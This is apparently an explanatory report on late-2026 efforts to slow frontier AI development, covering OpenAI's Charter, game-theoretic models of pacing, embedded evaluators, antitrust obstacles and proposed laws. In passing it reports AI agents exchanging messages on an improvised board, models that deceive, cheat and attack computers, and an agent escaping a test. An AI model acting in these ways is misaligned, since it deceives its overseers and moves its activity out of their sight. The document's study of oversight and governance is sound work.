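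Even a willing court would struggle to apply the Charter's wording. Someone would have to decide whether Anthropic, for example, is "value-aligned", and whether its chance of building AGI within two years is just above or just below 50%. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It also assumes that one project is clearly ahead, but in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index, so each could reasonably say that the other should stop.

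OpenAI has given little sign that it is preparing to keep its Charter's promise to step aside. The new principles it published in April 2026 do not mention the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI's *Our Principles* does say that the company will be open about when and why its principles change, and the Charter was still on its website in June, so the omission does not establish that OpenAI has withdrawn the promise. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm the commitment and describe how it would carry it out. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI could hold that view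 and still stop competing in an emergency, but its emphasis has moved a long way from the concern about a race expressed in the Charter.

The promise has some force because the public can judge OpenAI against it and an attorney general could cite it, but it is very unlikely to make OpenAI stop.

### What independent work can do about the race

Public models could slow the race if they were good enough to make winning less valuable. They are not, because they are built with a small fraction of the computing power the large firms use, and nothing suggests that Google or OpenAI has changed a release date because of BLOOM or Apertus. More money would help public models catch up, but it might also lead their makers to join the race, a risk most clearly illustrated by OpenAI's own history.

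The smaller projects are more useful on problems that the competing firms neglect. A frontier company has little commercial reason to fund a good Romansh model or to investigate how its contractors treat the people who label its data. Grants of a few million dollars can support substantial progress on such problems.

Fully open models also weaken any claim by a company that it can't disclose what a large model learned from, since the Swiss universities did so for 15 trillion tokens. A company may still want to keep secrets from competitors or avoid copyright lawsuits, but those are self-interested reasons for staying silent, and a regulator can weigh them as such.

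Open models are a poor substitute for access to the companies. The evidence that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board was in OpenAI's logs, so nobody could have discovered it by studying the open model OLMo. Outside researchers need the right to see such records, but a company that grants it when its rivals do not may worry about what those rivals will do with the findings.

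## Can rival companies agree to slow down, and does the law allow it?

A company risks less by accepting outside inspection or a slower schedule if its rivals accept the same terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why companies that would all rather slow down might keep racing.

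By December the heads of several frontier AI companies had publicly asked for a slower pace or for rules to enforce one, but they had not agreed on any limit.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September.

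In his first essay on the subject, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to its systems and staff. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

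Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about later dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

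Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman and Musk gave their support the same day, and Hassabis backed the general direction. But endorsing a direction is easier than accepting an obligation, and Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to embedded evaluators. Some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

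On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company said it would set up internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, but it leaves open the possibility of putting these steps into law later.

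The accord also contains no terms on speed, so Gan concluded that it would not slow the race. His model gives an idea of how much the accord could achieve through safety work alone. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, and the three racing companies put all the rest into capability, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, it would fall to 4%. Gan's model does not measure how well auditors work, so it can't show whether the accord's audits would catch a dangerous AI model.

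The companies' leaders spoke again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Amodei outlined a five-part law. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

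| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only by the companies' own promises | Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has made the same promise |
| White House Accord | No | Six companies have signed |
| A wait before a new model may help to build the next | No | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait |
| Limits on how far AI may surpass people | No | OpenAI has proposed them |

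Companies have also paused or delayed some of their own work, but each did so alone and can resume when it likes.

### When can a slowdown last without a law?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes two companies that care only about profit. Each can stop, advance at full speed, or choose any speed in between, and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. While the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. A company is "pacing" when it advances no faster than safety research.

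Write *g* for the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and *h* for the yearly rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety. A year of progress raises a company's own profit at rate *a* and lowers its rival's at rate *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*. If both companies race, each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so profits grow faster than they would under pacing by

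(1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

If *h* is below this value, the extra growth is worth more to the companies than the danger costs them, and a promise to pace will not last. If *h* is above

(1 − *g*)*a*,

then a company in front does better by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two values, the companies may end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. They can sustain pacing with a threat: both keep to the agreed speed, and if either breaks away, both race from then on.

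Suppose a year of full-speed progress multiplies a company's own profit by about 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 55%, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8. If safety research moves at half of full speed, the two boundaries are 10% and 50% a year.

These figures assume that each company sees the other's progress at once, but a company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between building a model and deploying it. During the delay, a company that breaks the agreement builds a lead, and by the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the lead is permanent. The table applies their formulas to the example, with companies that discount future profits at 25% a year.

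| Yearly rate of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing cannot last at all |
| 12% | 4 months |
| 15% | 9 months |
| 20% | 18 months |
| 30% | 37 months |
| 50% or more | Any delay |

When the danger is barely high enough to make an agreement worthwhile, a few months of secrecy are enough to make the agreement fail. Secrecy also means that two companies may race however great the danger is, because if each expects the other to race in secret, neither has a reason to hold back.

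The companies in this example would race even when the yearly rate of disaster is 9% and they can see everything their rivals do, because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted part of the harm to everyone else, they would agree to slow down at lower levels of danger.

Pacing is also harder to start when one company is ahead. In the model, the leader has to wait for the other company to catch up before they move forward together. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader loses so much by waiting that it prefers to keep racing. By this reasoning, late 2026 was a fairly good time for an agreement, since OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index and Google was close behind.

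In the model, the two companies know exactly how far safety research has got, but real companies disagree about whether a given AI system is safe. This is a serious practical difficulty, because one company could believe it was keeping its promise while its rival believed it was cheating.

### Who stops first?

*Racing to Ruin* examines a harder decision than whether to pause, because a company that stops can never resume. Danger rises as the technology advances, and at some point a company would be glad to stop if its rival stopped too.

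If two rival companies can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes far beyond that point. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then gain nothing by continuing, because pulling further ahead would add more danger than profit. Competition still has a drawback, since the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and often further.

This changes when a company is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. A company that stops alone loses ground every day until its rival finds out, and it is still exposed to any disaster the rival may cause. If the delay is long enough, both may race until a disaster happens. If the delay is fairly short, both will eventually stop, but later than they should, because each would rather stop second.

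Trust matters as well as information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, even two sensible companies race to disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, the chance that two sensible companies race forever becomes very small. If the odds that a rival is sensible rise tenfold, that chance falls roughly a hundredfold.

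More openness does not always help companies agree to stop early. At a moderate level of trust, if each company will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, both may wait for that news before stopping themselves, which would make the agreement fail. Early stopping works again only when detection becomes even faster, because then neither company gains anything by waiting.

These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, in which a company had more reason to cut corners if it knew a rival was close, because companies in that model choose their level of safety once and can't react afterwards. In the newer models, companies keep watching their rivals and can respond to a broken promise, so information about a rival's behaviour can sustain an agreement. The safest arrangement would give companies prompt proof that their rivals were keeping to the agreed pace, while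 revealing as little as possible about how close those rivals were to overtaking them.

### What embedded evaluators can add

Embedded evaluators could supply that proof. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. METR, for example, could see a powerful internal model months before its release, which would shorten the delay that makes cheating attractive in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In the situation *Racing to Ruin* describes, evaluators could confirm that a company had really stopped.

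This works only if the evaluators' findings reach someone who can act on them. If METR learned that one company was racing but had to keep it secret, the other companies would know no more than before. A bank supervisor reports to a regulator with the power to act, and rival banks do not see one another's accounts. An AI evaluator could likewise tell a regulator, or even the public, whether a company had kept to a limit, without describing the methods that improved its model.

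Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This worry is understandable, but the secrets a company most wants to keep are often about how it makes models more capable, and an evaluator has to know about that work to judge whether the company is racing.

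There is also little outside evidence for Anthropic's own 14-day wait, during which it may still use a new model for safety work. Tech Trenches objected that the company itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. The two are hard to separate. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

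Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, forbids agreements and conduct that restrict competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and they can charge more for it. Similarly, AI companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly could make customers wait longer for better products, while saving money on computing and continuing to sell the old ones.

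Courts judge most agreements between companies by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm to it. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal in themselves, or "per se". The law firm Holland & Knight warned that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a bare limit on output. In that case, the companies could not defend themselves by showing that they meant well or that nobody suffered. For breaking the law, a company can be fined $100 million or more, its managers can go to prison, and private parties can sue for three times their losses.

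Whether an agreement is legal may therefore depend on its form. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow capability development together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

Even under the rule of reason, a court may reject an agreement meant to protect public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that judges could not excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition itself was harmful. The engineers were essentially warning of a race to the bottom. Companies that want to slow AI development would be making a similar argument, so they would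 have to persuade a court that their case was different or persuade Congress to allow the agreement.

The Court had reasons to be strict. In 1969 the American government sued the country's large carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled, but if the allegation was right, they had together slowed research that would have protected the public. AI companies could also present an agreement as a safety measure when they wanted to spend less, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was real.

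The law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and companies can lawfully make similar decisions as long as each decides independently. Public promises fall somewhere between independent decisions and agreements. Tech Trenches described a pledge of June 2026 in which Anthropic said it would slow down only if every rival did. A plaintiff could call that an offer and a rival's public approval an acceptance. The defendants could reply that they were debating public policy and remained free to act independently. A private lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, dates from 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a plaintiff in an antitrust case has to prove that an agreement existed.

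Companies may also campaign together for a law. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors do not break the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for rules, even rules that would restrict competition. Amodei and Altman therefore take much less legal risk when they ask Congress to slow all the companies down than they would if they agreed between themselves how fast to develop AI.

### What companies may share

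Sharing safety findings is different from sharing plans. If Anthropic discovers that a certain kind of training teaches a model to cheat, it can tell OpenAI without either company promising to delay anything. Each still decides what to build and when to sell it. Customers may benefit, because both products improve.

Computer security offers a useful precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and differs from competitively sensitive facts such as prices and business plans. This reasoning applies well to a description of how an AI agent escaped from a test, but not to the dates on which each company plans to train its next model, which rivals would need to know to coordinate their pace.

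The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some further protection for joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government, they face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' separate research. Two companies could use it to study together how to monitor AI agents, but probably not to limit each other's training runs.

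A company unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge it. A favourable answer reduces the legal risk, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and the department can change its position. Companies have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, voted against the withdrawal.

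Informal support from the White House is weak protection against antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high. The companies argued that government officials had known and approved, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity without the formal approval that Congress had provided for. The 2026 accord does not limit the speed of AI development, but its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

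Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions. A narrow waiver could let companies exchange evidence about dangerous models and keep to a common waiting period while still forbidding them to discuss prices. Congress would have to write it carefully, because a broad waiver would allow the kind of cartel the Sherman Act is meant to prevent.

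### A law instead of an agreement

A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the government and not one another. It would also reduce the need for trust. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles that Amodei wants such a law to contain:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
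2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
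5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most specific of these. It is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build a more powerful one. It would also make a lead less valuable, because a company could not immediately use its best model to pull further ahead. But companies could keep training models during the wait with help from older AI, so a 90-day wait would usually delay progress by less than 90 days.

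The fifth principle could slow the race more, but it depends on numbers that Amodei does not give. A regulator would have to decide which abilities matter, how to measure them, and how much safety is enough. OpenAI's proposal has the same gap. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test their systems do not lose out to faster competitors, which implies that slower companies can lose out now.

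### Would the rules protect the giants?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules that they could afford to follow but smaller ones could not. He argued that audits and tests are fixed costs, which a big developer can spread over a single family of models, while many businesses make small, specialised models.

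The arithmetic supports his argument if a law covers every company. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than an hour and a half, on average. A start-up with yearly sales of $20 million would have to spend half of its revenue on compliance.

Amodei answers that the law should apply only to frontier companies. This protects most start-ups, but it leaves out some of the danger. As VandeHei and Allen noted, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law could cover models based on their capabilities rather than their developer, but then a small company with a very capable model would have to pay for the tests. Public funding would ease that burden and also stop developers from choosing their own examiners.

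A cartel is most worrying when the big companies agree on limits in private. A public law has to go through Congress and can be challenged in court. Big companies can still shape the details through lobbying, so Sacks's warning is a reason to look closely at which firms a bill covers and who would enforce it. A rule could still make the public safer even if Anthropic might profit from it.

### What about China?

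American law cannot bind developers in China. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the American companies could lose their lead, and a government they trust less than their own might develop AI first. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

The objection is weaker against a short delay. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a single 90-day wait would use up less than half of that lead, though a series of waits could use up all of it. Gan's model suggests that a limited delay would still be worthwhile. In the model, a common rule that could delay the most advanced AI by at most a year would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, and a rule without a time limit would reduce it to 6%. The model includes no foreign companies, so it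 doesn't estimate how much of that reduction would remain if Chinese developers kept going.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well by restricting its access to chips, and he supports three bills that would tighten export controls. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, one would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, and lawmakers were trying to add all three to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. Mowshowitz agrees with this approach and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies. But stricter controls may make China less willing to cooperate, which would make the international part of Amodei's plan harder.

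Cooperation between the United States and China would face the same two problems as cooperation between companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their models might apply to the two countries, which suggests that a treaty could last only if each side could see what the other was building and expected it to stop as promised. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not let either country inspect the other's data centres.

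### Are the proposals strong enough?

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that some AI safety experts also believed his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. VandeHei and Allen cite reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

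If nobody can make a superintelligent system safe, a ban has a clear advantage over pacing, because building one more slowly only postpones the disaster. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out if he were wrong.

A ban would be harder to define and enforce. Casar wants to forbid AI that is too powerful for humans to control, but nobody can be sure whether a system that does not exist yet will be controllable. Regulators would have to stop companies at an earlier point they could measure, such as an amount of computing power or the result of a particular test. They would then need much the same evaluators, tests and powers to block training as Amodei proposes. Casar and Amodei mainly disagree about where the limit should be and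 whether companies may ever cross it.

Mowshowitz also doubts that reports and audits will change much. A company determined to do the minimum could write a risk report that met every requirement and disclosed little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps a separate policy that guides its decisions. The law, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require an independent audit, limit how fast a company may develop AI or let the state block a dangerous model.

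Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule. Liability would give companies a reason to do more than the rules require. But it applies only after someone has been hurt, and no company could pay for the worst disasters, so he also wants regulation.

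Congress may be more receptive in 2027. The Business Times reported that large Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern about AI had made safety legislation more likely. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he said in September that he would never "stifle" AI.
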